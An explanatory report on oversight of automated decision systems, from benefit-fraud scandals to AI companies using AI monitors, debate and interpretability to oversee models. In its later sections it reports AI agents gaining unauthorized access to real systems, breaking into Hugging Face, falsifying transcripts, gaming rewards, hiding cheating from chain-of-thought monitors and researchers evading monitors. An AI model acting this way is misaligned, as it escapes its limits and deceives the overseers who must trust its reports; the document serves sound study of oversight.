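Cases that involved an investigator had a much lower error rate, but 44 percent is still very high for an accusation of fraud. The rate may be this high partly because staff could apply the same logic trees as the computer. A person who has to find fraud whenever a form is missing adds little to a program that does the same. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways, so the figures do not measure how much the investigators helped.

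Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85 percent is therefore the error rate for fraud accusations, not for overpayments. Many of these people may still have owed money, but not a penalty of several times the overpayment.

### The Dutch affair and the limits of blaming the model

The Dutch case was the only one of the three that involved machine learning, though it is the hardest to blame on a computer. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications staff should check by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory.

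But staff did much of the damage without the model. Investigators who suspected a childcare agency stopped payments to groups of parents who used it. The authority also made parents repay a full year's benefit over small mistakes, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent some parents into this system, so nobody can say how much of the harm better testing would have prevented.

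The government is still compensating parents. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch lower house, the government had recognized 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. It has budgeted €11.3 billion and aims to finish by the end of 2027. The average victim had received about €40,400 after a full assessment. These payments and the basic €30,000 awards came to about €1.7 billion, a quarter of the amount spent.

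The compensation program's quick first check missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later found to be victims, about a third of all recognized victims. The government learned this because every parent received the full assessment unless they declined it.

### Who forced the issue

Judges were the first outsiders to see what MiDAS was doing. In April 2014, six months after the launch, an administrative law judge threw out a fraud finding that he attributed to a "glitch". An audit released by Michigan's Auditor General in February 2016 found that judges had upheld only 8 percent of fraud findings on appeal, compared with 21 percent of the agency's other decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

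That was a strong sign of trouble, but people who appeal tend to have better cases than those who don't, and each ruling settled only one case. The agency could lose an appeal and still let MiDAS repeat the mistake in other cases. Australia had a similar problem. Community Legal Centres Australia says the scheme there continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging and several inquiries by oversight agencies. The department could accept each loss and keep using the method against everyone else.

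It is unclear who persuaded Michigan to turn off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. By then, claimants and their lawyers were criticizing the agency, and local journalists were investigating. The Auditor General's report came out six months after the change, so it can't have been the cause, although the auditors may already have been asking questions.

The courts forced what happened next. To settle one lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) said many of the settlement's terms reflected changes it had been making since 2015. Michigan later passed a law against basing a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

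In Australia, journalists and people who had received debt notices made the scheme a public controversy, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating it in early 2017, according to the national anti-corruption commission (NACC, 2026). An ombudsman can recommend that a department change a scheme but cannot order the department to stop it. The government stopped using averaging as the only basis for a debt in November 2019, when it was losing a test case in the Federal Court. The Australian Government's response to the royal commission quotes the royal commission's finding that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017.

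The Dutch case depended even more on persistence. A lawyer for some of the families, two members of parliament, and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept pressing for documents. In March 2017 an internal legal memo advised compensating one group of families, and that August the National Ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of them. The courts did not help much at first, because the highest administrative court accepted the strict repayment policy until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

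Legal consequences came late and rarely reached the people who had made the decisions. Michigan's final class action settlement, $20 million for about 3,200 people, won approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped, Bridge Michigan reported. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). That outcome would probably do little to deter an official planning a similar system.

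Michigan's replacement computer system opened on November 9, 2026, according to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026). The state wants it to automate routine tasks so staff have more time for complicated claims. How the agency handles suspected fraud will partly determine whether the new system avoids its predecessor's faults.

### Amsterdam tests a model and drops it

Amsterdam did much of its examination of Smart Check before using it. The city built the model to pick out welfare applications that staff should investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025.

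The developers chose an explainable model, which let staff see how much each input contributed to a score. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. When the developers tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. They changed the weight given to different cases in the training data, and the disparity largely disappeared.

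In 2023 the city tried the corrected Smart Check model on about 1,600 real applications. It did no better than caseworkers at choosing which ones to investigate. It also had a new bias against Dutch nationals and women, whom it wrongly flagged more often. The city abandoned the project that November after spending roughly €500,000.

The new bias could partly be chance, since 1,600 applications produce fairly few wrong flags to compare across groups. But the city only had to decide whether the model was worth using, and it didn't need proof of unfairness to reject a model that improved on nothing.

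Going back to caseworkers did not make the process fair either. People also have biases, and an agency that tests only its models will not find those biases. The pilot exposed real applicants to any mistakes, but it limited those mistakes to three months and one city.

The Amsterdam case is not independent of the childcare affair. The city designed Smart Check in a country whose government had just fallen over false accusations of benefit fraud, so its officials had an unusually good reason to look for bias. That scandal may have done more than any rule to prompt the test.

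### A US deadline with waivers

Governments have since written rules meant to get AI examined earlier. The most demanding is memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025. It applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. They must also train its operators, keep it under human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal.

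Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency has to report waivers to OMB and publish a summary. The chief AI officer is also supposed to promote AI within the agency, which makes that person an awkward choice to decide on waivers.

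The IRS shows how the deadline could pass with little change. The impact assessments described earlier were due in April 2026, but the agency planned to finish them in November. It should have stopped using the unassessed systems in April unless a waiver covered them. The deadline may still have had some effect, because the IRS partly restored its suspended independent reviews two months beforehand. However, one agency's response is weak evidence of how the rest of the government responded.

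A 2024 memorandum had already told agencies to adopt similar practices by December 2024. M-25-21 extended that deadline by sixteen months, including for agencies that had done nothing to meet it.

M-25-21 would not have applied to the systems behind the American and Australian scandals. Neither system belonged to the US federal government, and OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules people have written. A federal agency could therefore run a copy of MiDAS without having any of these duties under the memorandum.

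### Registers in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands

The UK and the Netherlands rely more on publicity. Since 2024, UK government policy has required departments to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The record describes what the tool does, how people oversee it and what risks it carries. The requirement is not set in law, so a department that publishes nothing can keep using the tool.

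Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published 33 records by that January. The committee thought this far too low, although the compliance rate cannot be calculated without a count of the tools that should have had a record. Departments have published more since. The Department for Work and Pensions' record of its advances model reports payments for 2024–25, which means this version appeared about three years after the model went into use.

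The Dutch Algorithm Register opened in December 2022. Government bodies use it to describe their algorithms, including each one's purpose and legal basis. They have no general legal duty to register, and they can keep using unregistered systems. In 2024, nearly two years after the register opened, the Netherlands Court of Audit found a registration rate of 5 percent. The cabinet has admitted that progress is slow.

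Both registers can include fixed rules as well as machine learning, which makes them broader than the American memorandum. But people mostly learn from a register that a system exists, and people in Australia and Michigan already knew that. Robodebt was in the government's published budget. The public did not know about the 2014 legal advice or how often MiDAS was wrong, and an agency's own short description might not include either. A register is more useful for exposing hidden systems, such as those the IRS left out of its inventory.

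### Which features go with real examination

In all of these cases, somebody had the power to stop the system. Michigan's agency turned off automatic fraud findings in a day, fifteen months after a judge had identified a problem. In the meantime, the pressure on the people who could stop the system had changed. The ombudsmen and lower-level judges who understood the problem earliest lacked that power.

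Outcome data mattered most where the people holding the data could act on them. Amsterdam had results from a pilot it had set up to help decide whether to continue. Michigan's appeal results were just as alarming, but they came from judges outside the agency, and officials did not treat them as a test of MiDAS. The review that measured the error rate took place only after the automatic findings had ended.

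Both the failures and the success involved outside examiners, so having one is not enough. Examiners did best when they could demand documents and legally require the agency to act, as the Michigan courts could. An examiner who handles complaints one at a time may change very little, even if every decision is right.

Deadlines have the weakest record. By the end of 2025, Dutch judges had set 17,937 decision deadlines for the office compensating parents, and it had missed 14,083 of them (79 percent), even though missing one could cost it a penalty payment. These deadlines did not concern AI testing, but they show what can happen when an organization lacks the capacity to comply. M-25-21 requires agencies that miss its deadline to stop using the system. This consequence is more useful because stopping a system does not require more staff, but it only works if someone checks whether the agency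 stopped.

A few cases cannot prove that any of these features causes better examination. The three scandals are famous because they went badly wrong, and an agency that quietly fixed a fault in its first month would not be on the list. Amsterdam may have tested its model because its officials were already cautious, in which case the same rules would help a careless agency less. The evidence best fits a combination in which somebody outside the agency sees the outcomes and somebody who can stop the system has to answer for leaving it on.

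## How AI companies use AI to oversee AI

Companies that build advanced AI often can't have a person check its work the way a benefits agency can send someone to investigate a flagged claim. Their models can write more code in a day than an engineer could carefully read in a month, and some of the work is hard even for specialists to judge. Training can make this worse, because if reviewers approve whatever looks right and the company trains its next model on their approval, the model may learn to produce work that looks right but isn't. Researchers in scalable oversight try to get around this problem, mostly by giving reviewers AI to help them.

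### Four methods

The simplest method is critique, in which a model is given a task and another model's answer and lists the faults it finds. A person then checks whether each fault is real, which is usually much quicker than searching the whole answer. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a critic for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had people insert bugs into code and describe them, so they knew what the critic should find. On naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's comments to a person's 63 percent of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it did so less often than the critic alone.

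In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In their test, the judge was a small program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59 percent of the time with random pixels and 89 percent of the time when two debaters chose them. Khan and colleagues tested debate on text in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People answered questions about a story they could not read, and got 88 percent right after following a debate between models that could read it, compared with 60 percent without help. But in 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one cannot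 point to the faulty step, even when it is clear that there must be one.

Companies also train models on another model's judgments. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People write a set of principles, and a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers to fit them. Then a model compares two answers to the same question and picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers train another model to predict those choices, and its predictions become the reward in the next round of training. People choose the principles and test the result, but they read few of the judgments in between. If the judge has a consistent fault, training passes it on to the new model, much as a caseworker's mistakes become training labels for DWP's advances model.

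Monitors watch a model while it works. Some read only its actions, while others also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the reasoning. But when they penalized a model in training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Developers who want to keep the chain of thought useful as evidence therefore have to avoid training on it.

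| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a person still checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | A task and an answer | A list of faults | Whether each fault is real |
| Debate | A question and two opposing answers | Arguments and a verdict | The points still in dispute |
| Training on AI judgments | Principles and pairs of answers | Rewards for training | The principles and the finished model |
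| Monitoring | Actions, reasoning or internal activity | A flag or risk score | The flagged cases |

### Reading internal activity

Some monitors skip the written reasoning and read the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put these numbers into words. One copy of the model turns a list of numbers into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when the new numbers match the old ones, because a good match suggests the description kept most of the information.

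It doesn't reward the pair for being truthful, so a description can be plausible but wrong. The researchers checked their main findings with other methods. When Anthropic used the technique to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although the model had not written that. Someone who read only the output could have mistaken good behavior in a test for good behavior in general.

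Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. It is working on them partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

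### What Anthropic and OpenAI run

One of Anthropic's monitors uses Claude to detect people misusing the company's models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation after each response. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether it refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 percent.

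As in fraud detection, most flags can be wrong when harmful cases are rare. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million conversations, the system would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 9,990 harmless ones, so only 7 percent of its flags would be correct. The priority score helps because reviewers can start with the highest-priority conversations.

The 78 percent also measures agreement with another AI system. Suppose the stronger classifier finds 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations and flags no harmless ones. Self-assessment would flag 624 of those 800, plus between none and all of the 200 the classifier missed. The true recall of self-assessment could be from 62 to 82 percent, and people would have to check unflagged conversations to narrow the range. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other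 methods had missed.

The companies also monitor their own AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, built in response, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The person gets involved only after the classifier has acted, which makes sense when a delay of minutes could do damage.

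OpenAI had a similar incident that month, when agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's current monitor of written reasoning wasn't running at the time, but it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, according to the company's report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026).

That is OpenAI's estimate of how its own monitor would have performed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to July 21, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this. Henry also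 notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, all on a small scale, so investigators who rely on what agents write are relying partly on the agents they are investigating.

In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI companies now oversee their internal agents mainly with AI monitors, often built from the companies' own models. They want outside evaluators to work inside a company and test its claims about its monitors, including that the monitors cover every place where agents run, would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and can be trusted. Their organization, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

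Oversight failed in the July incidents largely because monitoring was absent or incomplete. OpenAI's monitor was off, and Anthropic generally ran only automated reviews of a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The IRS's incomplete inventory left similar gaps in oversight.

### Incentives and capacity

When fraud agencies raise false alarms, most of the harm falls on the people they wrongly flag. An AI company's false alarms tend to burden the company itself, by interrupting its own agent and taking up its engineers' time, while a missed break-in may hurt somebody else, as it did Hugging Face. AI companies are therefore tempted to flag too little.

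Some of Anthropic's findings fit this pattern. The company trains models in simulated environments that reward them for completing tasks, but flawed environments can reward cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives, which kept them in use longer. The reviewers may just have been busy or mistaken. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

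But Anthropic has also slowed down to deal with such problems. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for repair. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to do this, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to, since models that cheat are worse products.

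The freeze had a lot to do with capacity. AI companies employ many of the specialists whom public bodies struggle to hire, but by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. An automated review could check every environment, but a person had to decide how to handle each flag, so adding AI at the first stage moved the backlog to the second. Unlike the IRS and the Pentagon, which were short of staff with the right skills, Anthropic had skilled staff but not enough of their time. That shortage could get worse as AI produces more of the work.

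Outside examiners have much less capacity. METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's work.

### Secrecy and METR's assessment

Public agencies mostly say they are hiding details from fraudsters, while AI companies also worry about competitors. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gave two reasons for redacting text: it could help people misuse AI, or it was commercially sensitive. METR could read all the redacted text and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

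METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster development leaves less time to test the monitors that oversee each new model. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

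Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company said it did so because confidential details might help its competitors move faster. That concern is reasonable, and speeding up competitors could even make AI harder to oversee. But the public has to take METR's word for much of the result. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see the benchmark trend, which was 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With other developers' models included, the figure was 1.4.

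METR's access also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models for the work, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. If a company withholds a record, METR can only report that it did, whereas GAO can take an agency to court.

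The terms on which outside reviewers can publish have varied. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a separate review of how it assessed the risk of its models acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions, but they had only its internal report to work from. METR learned much more in the November assessment but could publish less of what it learned.

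Even limited reviews have found faults. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. One problem was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion anyway because later evidence supported it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he was sceptical of these reports at first but came to value them because Anthropic was disclosing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

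### Labels

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

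METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody can measure precisely enough to distinguish 2, which crosses the threshold, from 1.97, which does not. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that, according to the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, that model had not met it. Both statements can be true, since the documentation is about a single model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole.

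Calling something a test can also reduce oversight. The Claude models in the July incidents were running without their usual cyber safeguards because evaluators wanted to measure what the models could do. That is a sound reason to turn safeguards off, but it also calls for closer monitoring, and Anthropic's monitoring was weaker for these tests than for its coding agents. The company also ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its filters against biological weapons off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the August risk report.

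### Where companies differ from public bodies

A developer can test a monitor on the same transcript repeatedly, changing one detail at a time, without disrupting a service people rely on, such as benefit payments. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its classifiers for biological weapons and compared the results with those of outsiders it paid to find weaknesses between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met its goal about three months early. The goal was to match or exceed what hundreds of participants could find.

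Anthropic has also trained a model to misbehave, giving it a kind of test subject that a fraud agency could not easily obtain. It trained the model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape its environment and attack other systems. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

A company that can run such tests may still leave parts of its system untested. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publication to clarify that it had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic got past existing monitors with modest effort, though METR judges in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that current models would find this very hard.

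Developers also suffer some of the consequences when their overseers fail. Anthropic had to pause cybersecurity evaluations and some of its training. Business customers can leave a company if they think its agents are dangerous, whereas DWP cannot lose claimants to a competitor. But a developer does not bear all the harm it might cause, and no company could compensate the public for a catastrophe.

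### Who checks the checker

An obvious objection to all of this is that an AI overseer is another AI system. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People cannot fully check the work of advanced AI unaided.
2. They therefore need an AI overseer.
3. The overseer may be mistaken or untrustworthy, so it needs checking too.
4. If people cannot fully check the overseer either, they need another AI to do it.
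5. The same is true of that AI, so the chain either goes on forever or ends with an AI that nobody has properly checked.

The research organization FAR.AI notes in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that a monitor reading only a model's outputs must be both trustworthy and capable enough to supervise that model. Reading the model's internal activity may reduce the need for a strong monitor, but in Fraser-Taliente's method the translators are copies of the model being examined.

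The fourth premise is weaker, because checking can be easier than doing. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 is right. Likewise, a person who could not have found a bug in a large program can often confirm it once a critic has pointed to the line. This works much less well when the critic reports that there are no bugs, because the person has no specific line to check. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda similarly argued in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that researchers can find evidence of deception inside a model, but that proving there is none seems extremely hard, because they may have missed it.

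People can also judge an overseer without following its reasoning, by giving it cases whose answers they already know. If a monitor catches all 300 planted examples of misbehavior, its miss rate on similar examples is probably below 1 percent, but it may be higher on other cases. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI monitor looked for agents secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong its model was compared with the agent's. A monitor that passes this year may fail against next year's agents, so the developer has to repeat the test with each new model. A capable agent might also recognize a planted case and behave differently in a real one.

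Random human review avoids that problem because the cases are real, but like any random sample, it can easily miss rare errors. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. At ten minutes each, that would take one person more than 25 years. Reviewers also have to recognize the problem, and some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed warnings that were correct.

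None of these replies removes the need to trust something, but the argument requires more certainty than anyone demands of human overseers. A company can stop adding checks when the remaining risk is low enough for what the AI is allowed to do. Added checks reduce the risk faster if they fail independently. Two overseers that each miss one case in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their errors were unrelated, but still one in ten if they missed the same cases.

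## When the AI overseer shares the errors of the AI it checks

Most pairs of overseers have partly correlated errors, and so do an overseer and the model it checks. If a model misreads a rule about leap years and writes faulty code, an overseer that misreads the rule in the same way will approve the code without warning anyone.

### What overlap costs

Suppose two overseers each miss a share m of all errors. If their misses are independent, both miss m². If their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is:

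m² + r × m(1 − m)

An r of 0 means that one overseer's misses don't help predict the other's, and an r of 1 means that both miss exactly the same errors. If each overseer misses 20 percent of errors, both miss the same 4 percent when r is 0, 12 percent when r is 0.5, and 20 percent when r is 1. The second overseer therefore catches 80 percent of the errors the first one missed when r is 0, but only 40 percent when r is 0.5.

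Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for overseers with different miss rates, p and q:

pq + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

An overseer that makes different errors can still be a bad choice if it is less accurate. Suppose a company has a monitor that misses 10 percent of errors. Adding a similar monitor with the same miss rate, and a correlation of 0.4 between the two monitors' misses, would leave 4.6 percent of errors undetected. Adding a very different monitor that misses 30 percent, with a correlation of 0.15, would leave 5.1 percent undetected.

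Larger panels have the same problem. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of r provides about as much information as n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r] judges whose errors are uncorrelated. At an r of 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.8 such judges, and adding more never raises that figure above 2.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train most language models on overlapping text, much of it from the internet, so a popular misconception can end up in all of them. Models from one supplier may also share an architecture, or one may have been trained on another's output. Similar training methods could give models from different suppliers the same habits. Some questions are also hard enough that even models with little in common may fail on them.

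*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests for such effects in the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. In that dataset, sharing a supplier added about 7 percentage points to the agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for supplier and architecture.

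These percentages describe which wrong answers two models choose when both are wrong. They do not give r, which depends on how often both are wrong at once. They still matter for oversight because when two models give different wrong answers, the disagreement can alert somebody.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 percent to 41. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate models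 made more similar mistakes.

The researchers could not prove that similarity caused the higher marks. To do so, they would have had to make a model less similar without making it less capable. Developers have since replaced the models used in both 2025 studies, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

### Newer models from different suppliers

If mistakes grow more alike as models improve, newer models should share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three suppliers. Each model judged which response was better in 400 pairs. They were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that each err 8 percent of the time would both be wrong on 4.8 percent of pairs, about seven times the 0.6 percent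 expected if their errors were independent. The researchers measured a shared error rate 7.7 times as high as independence would predict.

They also tested three of Google's Gemini models and five small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The results on the same 400 pairs were:

| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
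| Five open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude, Grok and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The least independent panel was the most accurate, so a buyer who chose judges only for their independence would get a less accurate panel. But on a second set of 300 pairs, where the leading models lost most of their advantage, the mixed panel of eleven was the most accurate.

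Using models from different suppliers made little difference to how strongly their errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different suppliers and 0.40 between the Gemini models. Adjusting for how hard the weaker models found each pair barely changed the result. Extra training on preferences did not make the errors of three small models more alike, and the researchers do not know what causes the correlation.

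*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, but its data could not separate the possible causes. One possible cause was disagreement among the human raters, whose answers served as the answer key. If the raters got an answer wrong, two judges that got it right would both be marked wrong, so some of the measured correlation may come from the raters' mistakes.

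Weaker models can catch some of the errors that stronger ones share, but they also disagree with the stronger models more often. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Based on the formula and each group's average accuracy, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5 percent of pairs and disagree on 11 percent. A leading model and an open-weight one would both be wrong on 4.8 percent and disagree on 35 percent. Someone would therefore have to settle about three times as many disagreements for a fairly small reduction in shared errors.

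Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit among 15 open-weight models judging whether claims were true. They used simple classifiers to read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families, instead of the same one, cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Reading internal activity instead of the models' answers reduced shared errors from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims, but this was because the classifiers were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. Anthropic's monitors that read internal activity could therefore be better than ones that read text and still miss many of the same problems.

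Taking a vote among several models does not solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with those of 100 people per question. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Even when the models were unanimous, they were right only 91 percent of the time. Most of these models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

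*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote often failed to pick its answer. No model was right on the remaining 1.6 percent, so no way of choosing among the answers could have helped. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that correlations between pairs understated how often all the models failed together, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended questions. The formula for two overseers therefore predicts the failures of a large panel poorly.

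### When the overseer is weaker

An overseer also has to be capable enough to follow the work it checks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a difference in ability matters, using four games in which one model tries to get past another. The overseer had to judge a debate, find a backdoor (a hidden flaw) in code, identify a disguised player in the party game Mafia, or stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

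They rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess. A player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Across a total difference of 400 points, and with the best number of steps, oversight would succeed this often:

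| Game | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
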